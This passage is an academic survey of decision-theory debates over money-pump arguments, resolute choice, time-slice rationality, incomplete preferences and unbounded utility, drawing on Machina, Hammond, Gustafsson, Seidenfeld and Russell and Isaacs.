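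Machina's view also has a drawback in Raiffa's urn example, because it lets Rhoda's choice after drawing a white ball depend on what an orange one would have paid. Raiffa asked whether someone who has drawn a white ball should care about that, and it seems natural to say no. Rhoda chooses the certain million if an orange ball would have paid a million, and the gamble if it would have paid nothing. In the second case, on Machina's view, she is choosing between Allais's two long shots, and she prefers the one that could win $5 million. Two people with Rhoda's preferences could each hold a white ball and face the same options, yet choose differently because of a prize that neither can win.

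To show that the past can matter, Machina describes a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. Once the coin has favoured Abigail, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat, and it would be odd to say she should want to toss the coin again.

Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one, so the mother needs to consider only the outcomes she can still bring about. This seems right about the mother, but then Machina's example doesn't help Rhoda, because taking the gamble after a white ball isn't unfair. Rhoda could say that she would regret losing the million, but Buchak wanted to defend such preferences without appealing to regret.

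Machina's view also protects agents only if they have already taken risks. The academic's exchanges involve no chance, so she has no past risks to consider and still pays her $20. To avoid paying, she would need a reason to follow her plan that doesn't depend on past risks.

### Hammond's case for separability

Hammond (1992) takes the opposing view in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, requiring an agent at any point in a decision tree to choose as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. Hammond calls this requirement "almost tautological", because an agent that has reached a point in a tree faces only what follows. On this view, an earlier recommendation has no force if it conflicts with what the agent should do now.

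Hammond adds a second requirement, which he calls consequentialism. An agent's choices should depend on the consequences it can bring about, and the shape of the decision tree shouldn't matter in itself. Together, these requirements lead to independence. Suppose an agent would choose X over Y, and it has a probability p of facing that choice and otherwise gets Z. Under the first requirement, it should still take X if the choice comes up, so overall it gets X with probability p and Z otherwise.

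Now suppose the agent must choose between X and Y before chance decides whether it will get Z. It can bring about the same lotteries as before, so by consequentialism it must choose X again. It therefore prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z with the same probabilities.

Rhoda can't satisfy both requirements. If she is sophisticated, she ends up with the mixed gamble when she chooses after the draw and the certain million when she chooses before it, although the same lotteries are available either way. If she is resolute, she gets the same result in both cases, but after a white ball she refuses a gamble she would accept if she were choosing afresh.

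Hammond's first requirement is less of a tautology than it looks. Nobody disputes that after the draw Rhoda can do only what is still open to her, but the requirement also commits her to choosing as if she had never drawn from the urn, which Machina rejects.

Hammond concedes that resolute agents can count keeping or breaking an earlier resolution as one of the consequences if the resolution matters to the decision. If Rhoda cares about keeping her word to herself, she is choosing between "the million, with my resolution kept" and "the gamble, with my resolution broken". She would face a different choice if she had made no resolution, so she can refuse the gamble without violating either requirement.

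In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) proves that an agent can avoid predictable mistakes in every finite decision tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. Savage described an example of such a mistake. A car costs $2,134.56 without a radio and $2,228.41 with one, and a man who has decided to buy the car thinks of adding the radio. The extra $93.85 seems small next to the price of the car, but he wouldn't pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car, so he can see in advance that buying it would be a mistake.

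The result about completeness depends partly on how Hammond defines indifference. Hammond counts an agent as indifferent between two options if neither would be a mistake to choose. By this definition, the tenant's gaps between the flats count as indifference, so her preferences violate transitivity. Someone who thinks a preferential gap differs from indifference will reject the definition.

Another response depends on what Rhoda ultimately cares about. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that her attitudes to gambles either help to define her ends or matter only because of the outcomes that gambles lead to. If certainty is one of her ends, she may be willing to pay for it, and losing money over time doesn't prove that she pursued her ends badly. If she cares only about outcomes, the paper argues that the case against her still fails, because she would seem to give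 up nothing of value by setting aside her attitude to risk to keep to a plan.

### Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice

Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice stops looking plausible once its defenders explain how it works. Suppose Rhoda still prefers the gamble after a white ball but refuses it because of her plan. Gustafsson objects that this is irrational if her preference already takes account of everything she cares about. Rhoda might reply that the plan has served her well, since $999,000 is better than the ticket she would have had without it. But after the white ball, the alternative to the money is the gamble, not that ticket, and she now prefers the gamble.

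This is a strong objection to anyone who admits that the agent's present preference conflicts with the plan. It clearly applies to the academic, who would have to turn down contract C while preferring it to A, but not to Machina's agent, which doesn't prefer the gamble.

Perhaps adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so that Rhoda no longer wants the gamble when she is offered it. Gustafsson answers that if an agent has to abandon its preferences to avoid exploitation, that suggests something was wrong with them. He is therefore not troubled by evidence that people don't let anyone exploit them for long, because they may have learned that their preferences were flawed. This answer is persuasive about the academic, whose new preferences would no longer run in a circle, but it is weaker if Rhoda changes her mind about one gamble and keeps her general attitude to risk.

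Gustafsson also points out that changing one's preferences is a further option, which the original decision tree didn't include. If we add this option and attach a high enough cost to it, the agent will decide not to change its preferences and will face the original exploitation scheme again. This works because a money-pump argument needs only one possible situation in which the agent loses. However, Gustafsson's argument assumes that forming a plan and keeping to it requires an extra mental operation that a trader could make expensive, and McClennen's supporters would dispute that.

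A plan might instead remove the agent's ability to do anything else. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. But most people who make a plan know that they can still break it, and Rhoda has no way to bind herself as Odysseus did. Arntzenius and colleagues also hold that a rational agent may be unable to bind itself. This objection seems decisive, because an agent that can bind itself faces a different problem from the one the trader set.

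Finally, the agent might care about keeping to its plan for its own sake. In the Upfront Money Pump, the academic could then prefer "A, with my plan kept" to "C, with my plan broken", even though she prefers C to A when no plan is involved. Gustafsson calls this preference irrational. Whatever reasons she had for making the plan no longer apply at the third offer, and having made it does not itself give her a reason to follow it.

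Gustafsson takes the same view of someone who hates being money-pumped. If the academic knows that she will take B later, she can't expect to keep A, whatever she does now. He therefore thinks she should treat the loss of A as a sunk cost, even at the first offer, and shouldn't mind paying $20 when she could have kept A for free.

These last objections assume much of what is in dispute. Many people care about keeping resolutions, such as a private promise to run a marathon, and it isn't obvious that they are irrational. Gustafsson admits that he is restricting what people may care about, which a purely formal decision theory wouldn't do. Some restriction seems necessary, because otherwise an agent could excuse any pattern of choices by claiming to value the pattern. But the objection then depends on a view about which desires are reasonable, and a money pump can't establish that view.

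The most modest form of resolute choice largely avoids these objections because it never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Gustafsson calls this form the Conservative Approach, and Thornley's policy resembles it. But it can't help Rhoda or the academic, because they prefer to break their plans.

### Judging moments instead of sequences

A more radical view, time-slice rationality, makes plans unnecessary as a defence. The philosophers Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss hold that rationality applies to a person at a particular moment. What someone should do now depends on their present beliefs and desires, and their past attitudes matter only as another person's might, for example as evidence. On this view, no basic requirement of rationality connects a person's choices at different times, so a predictable loss over time needn't reveal any fault.

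Arntzenius and colleagues defend a similar idea with a story about a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, and he accepts. As he comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He accepts every evening and never reaches Heaven. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the objection that his pattern of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. They argue that a rule about the whole pattern couldn't motivate him, because each evening he has only one decision to make. They conclude that if every choice is rational, there are no grounds in decision theory for blaming him.

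According to Gustafsson, Hedden supports this view by comparing a person's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Most theorists don't call either of them irrational. A person whose earlier and later selves together produce a bad result might not be irrational either.

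Gustafsson answers that the players have a dilemma only because they want different things. In a money pump, the agent's preferences stay the same and each later self knows what the earlier ones did, so the selves should find it easy to coordinate.

This answer works well for the academic. At the first offer, she already prefers C to A and B to C, so she approves of everything she would do at the later offers. Since her earlier and later selves don't conflict, her circular preferences are the obvious explanation for why she pays. The answer is less convincing for Rhoda. Before the draw, she wants her later self to refuse the gamble, but after a white ball she wants to accept it. Her earlier and later selves disagree about what she should do, even though they rank gambles in the same way.

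### What time-slice rationality leaves standing

Defenders of time-slice rationality can accept that a money pump would work against an agent and still deny that the agent's preferences are irrational. They can say this about the academic's $20, Rhoda's fee, the $5 Elga's agent misses out on, and Lin's taxi fare. They can also reject Lewis's Dutch book argument for a rule about updating beliefs, because the agent places some bets before learning something and the rest afterwards.

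They can still criticise circular preferences on other grounds. If the dean offers the academic a choice of all three contracts, she will prefer some other contract to whichever she takes. Gustafsson notes that this may itself be a sign of irrationality, and it involves only one choice. The tenant and Rhoda don't face a similar problem, because the tenant can take A or B rather than A−, and Rhoda can choose the plan with the highest risk-weighted value. So time-slice rationality removes the main argument from exploitation against incomplete preferences and against violations of independence, but leaves a case against circular preferences.

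The view also makes it harder to criticise some behaviour that looks foolish. Suppose that every morning a woman is 60% confident of rain and buys, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains. Every afternoon she is only 40% confident, though she has learned nothing new, and she sells the ticket for 40 cents. If her evidence supports only one degree of confidence, she is making a mistake at at least one of these times. But if it permits both, a defender of time-slice rationality can't fault her at either time, although she loses 20 cents a day.

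Gustafsson also traces every irrational sequence to a failure at a particular moment. But he uses the loss as evidence of a fault in preferences the agent has all along, whereas Hedden denies that it is evidence of any fault.

This dispute doesn't arise when all the bets are offered at once. An agent that pays $1.20 for a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain in a single purchase would have been better off refusing, whether or not it rains. Elga's argument doesn't work in this setting, because an agent that considers both of his bets together can see that taking both is better than refusing both.

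An ordinary Dutch book can reveal a fault in an agent's credences at a single moment, even if the bets come an hour apart. If the agent's credences in rain and in no rain are both 0.6 at noon, it already has the divided mind that Armendt described, whether or not a bookmaker ever sells it the second bet. But in Lewis's case, the agent's credences may be coherent both before and after it learns something, so any fault would lie in how they change.

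## If one assumption goes, do the arguments for the others survive?

An agent that gives up one axiom of expected utility theory may still want to keep the rest, and money-pump arguments are among the main reasons for keeping them. But some of these arguments assume the axiom the agent has given up. Gustafsson defends the axioms one after another, and the later arguments use the conclusions of the earlier ones.

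### What the money pumps borrow from one another

| What the argument defends | Axioms it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Completeness | None |
| Having no circular preferences | None |
| Not choosing as people do in Allais's and Ellsberg's examples | None |
| Weak independence | None |
| Transitivity | Completeness |
| Strong independence | Completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity and strong independence |

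Both versions of independence apply when an agent prefers X to Y and compares a chance of X with the same chance of Y, with the same third option otherwise. Weak independence forbids it to prefer the chance of Y, while strong independence requires it to prefer the chance of X. Expected utility theory needs the strong version.

Having incomplete preferences therefore doesn't justify having circular ones or making Allais's choices. The tenant who can't rank two flats might still rank three job contracts in a circle, and the dean could exploit her as easily as he exploits the academic.

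In the later arguments, completeness mainly rules out patterns of preference that contain a preferential gap. Suppose a traveller prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo, but is indifferent between a 10% chance of each. He would still prefer Rome to Oslo if his room in Rome were slightly smaller. But he prefers a 10% chance of Rome with the normal room to a 10% chance of Rome with the smaller room, so by transitivity he also prefers a 10% chance of Oslo to a 10% chance of Rome with the smaller room. This reversal violates weak independence, and a trader can exploit it.

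If the traveller instead has a gap between the two 10% chances, the gap can remain even if the room is smaller. He then need not prefer the chance of Oslo, so the reasoning stops there. Gustafsson can then object only that the traveller's preferences are incomplete, and that objection depends on the disputed Precaution Money Pump.

Transitivity is similar. Someone might prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but have a gap between X and Z. These preferences contain no cycle, and adding a preference for X over Z would make them complete and transitive. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cites Bossert and Suzumura's general result that an agent's preferences can be completed in this way exactly when they contain no cycle with at least one strict preference, which is the kind of cycle Petersen rules out.

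Cycles that contain some indifference are harder to defend. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still indifferent if the trip to Boston costs a dollar. One of Gustafsson's replies is to run the Precaution Money Pump with indifference in place of gaps. Another uses three gambles:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Boston | Boston for $1 | Austin |
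| Gamble 2 | Boston for $1 | Austin | Boston |
| Gamble 3 | Austin | Boston | Boston for $1 |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1 and equally good in the other states, so this person should prefer it. For the same reason, they should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. Their preferences are then circular, so the Upfront Money Pump works on them. If they had gaps instead of indifference, the argument would need the principle that an agent should choose an option that is better in some states and worse in none. Thornley rejects that principle.

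The argument for continuity depends on the most axioms. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. If this person had two bars and some risk of death, they would pay a fixed sum to remove the risk, however small it was. A trader could collect this sum even when the person would almost certainly have survived anyway. This is close to exploitation, but the person does get the risk removed in return.

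All these arguments also assume decision-tree separability. An agent that follows Thornley's policy violates separability, because it refuses options that are worse than something it has already turned down. But the policy doesn't protect an agent that violates weak independence. In the money pump for weak independence, the agent strictly prefers the exchange when the trader offers it, so the argument needs only the weaker assumption that an agent takes an option if it strictly prefers that option to everything else still available. Thornley's policy is compatible with that assumption.

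### Expected utility with a set of utility functions

An agent can give up completeness and still satisfy even strong independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* describes a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but can't decide how many apples an orange is worth. We can represent these preferences with two utility functions, one that counts each apple as worth three oranges and one that counts each orange as worth three apples.

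| | 3 × apples + oranges | Apples + 3 × oranges |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 |
| Gain 4 apples, lose 2 oranges | 10 | −2 |
| Lose 2 apples, gain 4 oranges | −2 | 10 |
| Gain one of each | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the two trades | 4 | 4 |

The consumer prefers one option to another only if both functions give the first a higher expected utility. It therefore prefers gaining one of each fruit to making no trade, but it has a gap between making no trade and each of the two trades.

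To see why independence holds, let u be either function and mix X and Y with the same option Z. The inequality

p × u(X) + (1 − p) × u(Z) > p × u(Y) + (1 − p) × u(Z)

is true exactly when u(X) > u(Y), because the terms for Z cancel. If both functions rank X above Y, they also both rank the mixture with X above the mixture with Y. The consumer's preferences are transitive too, because each function's ranking is. So the consumer never has the traveller's combination of a preference for Rome and a gap between equal chances of Rome and Oslo.

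In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and denied that rationality requires a person to rank every pair of lotteries. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that, under mild technical conditions, a set of utility functions can represent any preferences over lotteries that satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. Giving up completeness therefore doesn't force an agent to give up anything else in the theory.

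The consumer prefers the coin toss to making no trade, although it doesn't prefer either possible result to making no trade. The drawback is that this violates Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if one of its possible results is better than one of the other's. A consumer that keeps Negative Dominance and drops independence would have a gap between the toss and no trade. If its violations of strong independence were all gaps, the pump for weak independence wouldn't work against it.

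### Seidenfeld's comparison

Theorists who wanted to allow Allais's choices usually gave up independence. Seidenfeld's *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988) compared this with giving up ordering, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. According to the journal's *Editors' Note* on the debate, Seidenfeld argued that giving up independence makes a person's choices over time incoherent, but that giving up ordering in the way Isaac Levi proposed does not. In Levi's theory, an agent can have several probability and utility functions and may choose only options that are best according to at least one of them.

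The argument relies on substitution. If an agent would be indifferent between two options at some later point, replacing one with the other at that point shouldn't change which plans are acceptable now. Rhoda, the risk-averse agent from Buchak's theory, violates this rule. She values a half chance of $100 at $25. Suppose she can take $20 now or wait for a fair coin toss, which gives her $25 on tails and a choice between $25 and $10 on heads. Waiting guarantees her $25, so she waits.

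If the coin landed heads, Rhoda would be indifferent between the $25 and a half chance of $100. But if the half chance replaces the $25, she values waiting at only $18.75 before the toss, as in the earlier example, so she takes the $20.

The consumer with two utility functions passes this test. It is indifferent between two options only if each function values them equally, so swapping one for the other in any plan doesn't change the plan's value on either function. If the consumer neither prefers one of the options nor is indifferent between them, the rule doesn't apply.

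Rhoda can object that the rule assumes independence, since before the toss she isn't indifferent between getting $25 on heads and getting the gamble on heads. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, traces the dispute over this objection. Seidenfeld tried to prove the rule without assuming independence, and Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that the proof was invalid. Seidenfeld answered that the proof applies only to agents whose preferences are stable throughout, so Rabinowicz set out to clarify what stability means. This matters for Rhoda because her preference between two plans can change even though she always uses the same formula to value gambles.

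*What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* finds Seidenfeld's argument more persuasive than most readers have thought, and takes the main question to be how to model later choices between options that the agent finds equally good. Suppose heads gave Rhoda a choice between $25 and the half chance of $100. She could plan to take the $25 and keep to that plan without going against any preference, because she would be indifferent between the two. Thornley recommends the same modest kind of resoluteness to agents with gaps in their preferences.

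But Rhoda loses this defence if the prize is slightly larger, say $104. She then values the gamble at $26 and will prefer it to $25 if the coin lands heads. She foresees this and values waiting at $19, so she takes the $20. If she had waited and then taken the $25, she would have been $5 better off however the coin landed, but she would have had to act against her preference after the toss. Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences never have to do that, which supports Seidenfeld's view that the two departures from expected utility theory aren't equally serious.

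McClennen and Hammond both replied to Seidenfeld. McClennen preferred to keep ordering and give up independence, which suits his defence of resolute choice, since a resolute Rhoda would wait and take the $25. Hammond opposed weakening either requirement. But his later proof derives independence only by considering sequences of choices, whereas completeness follows from the definition of preference alone. The proof therefore gives the consumer with two utility functions little reason to think that the gaps in its preferences are a fault in themselves.

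The comparison also depends on what counts as incoherence. Levi's rule doesn't by itself protect the tenant from Chang's pump, because each swap is best according to one of her utility functions. She passes Seidenfeld's test but still needs something like Thornley's policy to avoid losing money.

### Can gaps rescue unbounded utility?

An agent can give up completeness and keep the other axioms, but this doesn't let it keep unbounded utility too. Russell and Isaacs assume completeness throughout their paper, but the contradiction Lin ran into over two St Petersburg tickets, A and B, doesn't depend on it. Lin values finite gambles at their expected payout, so dominance and transitivity require her to prefer each ticket to any finite sum. The countable sure-thing principle then requires her to prefer A to B and B to A, so she can't escape the contradiction by leaving the tickets unranked.

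Russell and Isaacs also give a version with one kind of ticket, which doesn't assume completeness either. A lottery gives Lin one of infinitely many identical St Petersburg tickets. Whichever ticket she gets, her chances of each prize are the same, so the lottery is itself a St Petersburg gamble. Each ticket can be matched with a different cash prize of the same probability, and is better than that prize. By the countable version of independence, the lottery over tickets is therefore better than the lottery over prizes. But the lottery over prizes is also a St Petersburg gamble, so the gamble would be better than itself.

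Completeness matters to the story in which Lin loses her taxi fare, because it guarantees that she prefers at least one of the tickets with $50 to the other ticket without it. If she couldn't rank A against B plus $50, she could stay at home. But A and B offer the same chances of the same prizes, so if she cares only about those chances, she is indifferent between the tickets and must prefer either one with $50 to the other without it.

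Some philosophers take infinite cases as a reason to give up completeness. Russell and Isaacs report that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2009 that, given some modest-looking assumptions, an agent with unbounded utility can't care only about the probabilities of outcomes. Meacham turned this proof into an argument against completeness. Russell and Isaacs reply that the countable sure-thing principle already rules out the unbounded utilities the argument depends on. Meacham's argument is therefore most useful to someone who has given up that principle.

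Gaps in an agent's preferences can prevent the contradiction if they are wide enough to block its first step. Suppose an agent has two utility functions for money, one that values x dollars at x and one that values them at 1 − 1/x. The bounded function values a St Petersburg ticket the same as $3. If A pays $16, the linear function ranks B above the $16 and the bounded function ranks it below, so the agent's preferences have a gap there. Since the agent doesn't prefer B for some of the amounts A could pay, the countable principle doesn't require it to prefer B overall.

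This agent no longer has unbounded utility the way Lin does, because it doesn't prefer a ticket to every finite sum. If it applied one linear and one bounded function to saving lives, it would have no preference between saving 700 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving everyone on Earth. An agent with only the bounded function would have to save the 700, and one that added the two functions would be reckless. This agent avoids both results by requiring the two to agree, but it has no preference in many cases where the functions differ.

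### Is there still a reason to bound utility without the sure-thing principle?

Russell and Isaacs's argument against preferences like Lin's applies only to people who accept the finite sure-thing principle. Rhoda rejects that principle, so the argument gives her no reason to bound her utility.

Her aversion to risk might seem to make a bound unnecessary. If she values every dollar equally, a St Petersburg ticket is worth

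2 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/16 × 4 + 1/64 × 8 + … = 3

dollars to her. But suppose the prizes are $4, $16, $64 and so on, with the same probabilities as before. The value becomes

4 + 1/4 × 12 + 1/16 × 48 + 1/64 × 192 + … = 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + …

which has no limit. Rhoda now values the ticket above every sum it could pay, just as Lin does.

A trader could therefore exploit Rhoda with two of these tickets, as in Lin's case. She can already lose money over Allais's finite gambles, so if she thinks such losses don't show irrationality, or avoids them by committing to a plan, she can treat this loss the same way. But this loss can be larger. In the Allais case, she would pay at most $9,900 to cancel the trader's offer. With the larger tickets, the trader could charge her $1 million to cancel an exchange that costs $2 million, which she would otherwise accept once she knew what her own ticket paid.

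Rhoda can still appeal to other arguments for bounding utility that don't use the sure-thing principle, but Russell and Isaacs find them weak. One relies on the intuition that nobody should give up a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. They distrust this intuition because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. James Joyce argues instead that unbounded utilities lead to infinite ones, which violate dominance because a certainty of infinite value and a chance of it get the same utility. Russell and Isaacs answer that this is a problem only for theories with a single positive infinite number.

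Rhoda has a stronger reason to bound her utility. She accepts that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other, at least when the other has finitely many possible results. If she extends this principle to her larger ticket, which is better than each of its possible prizes, the ticket is better than itself. Beckstead and Thomas found the same contradiction for reckless agents. She rejects the sure-thing principle because the value of part of a gamble depends on the rest, but this gives her no reason to reject a principle about whole gambles and their final results. If her utility had a ceiling, at least one possible prize would be better than the ticket, and the contradiction would disappear.

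An agent that rejects the sure-thing principle can also avoid the contradiction without bounding its utility. Under Easwaran's rule, an agent can give infinite weight to the worst outcome. It would then value the larger ticket at more than $4, the smallest prize, but less than $4.01, however large the other prizes were.
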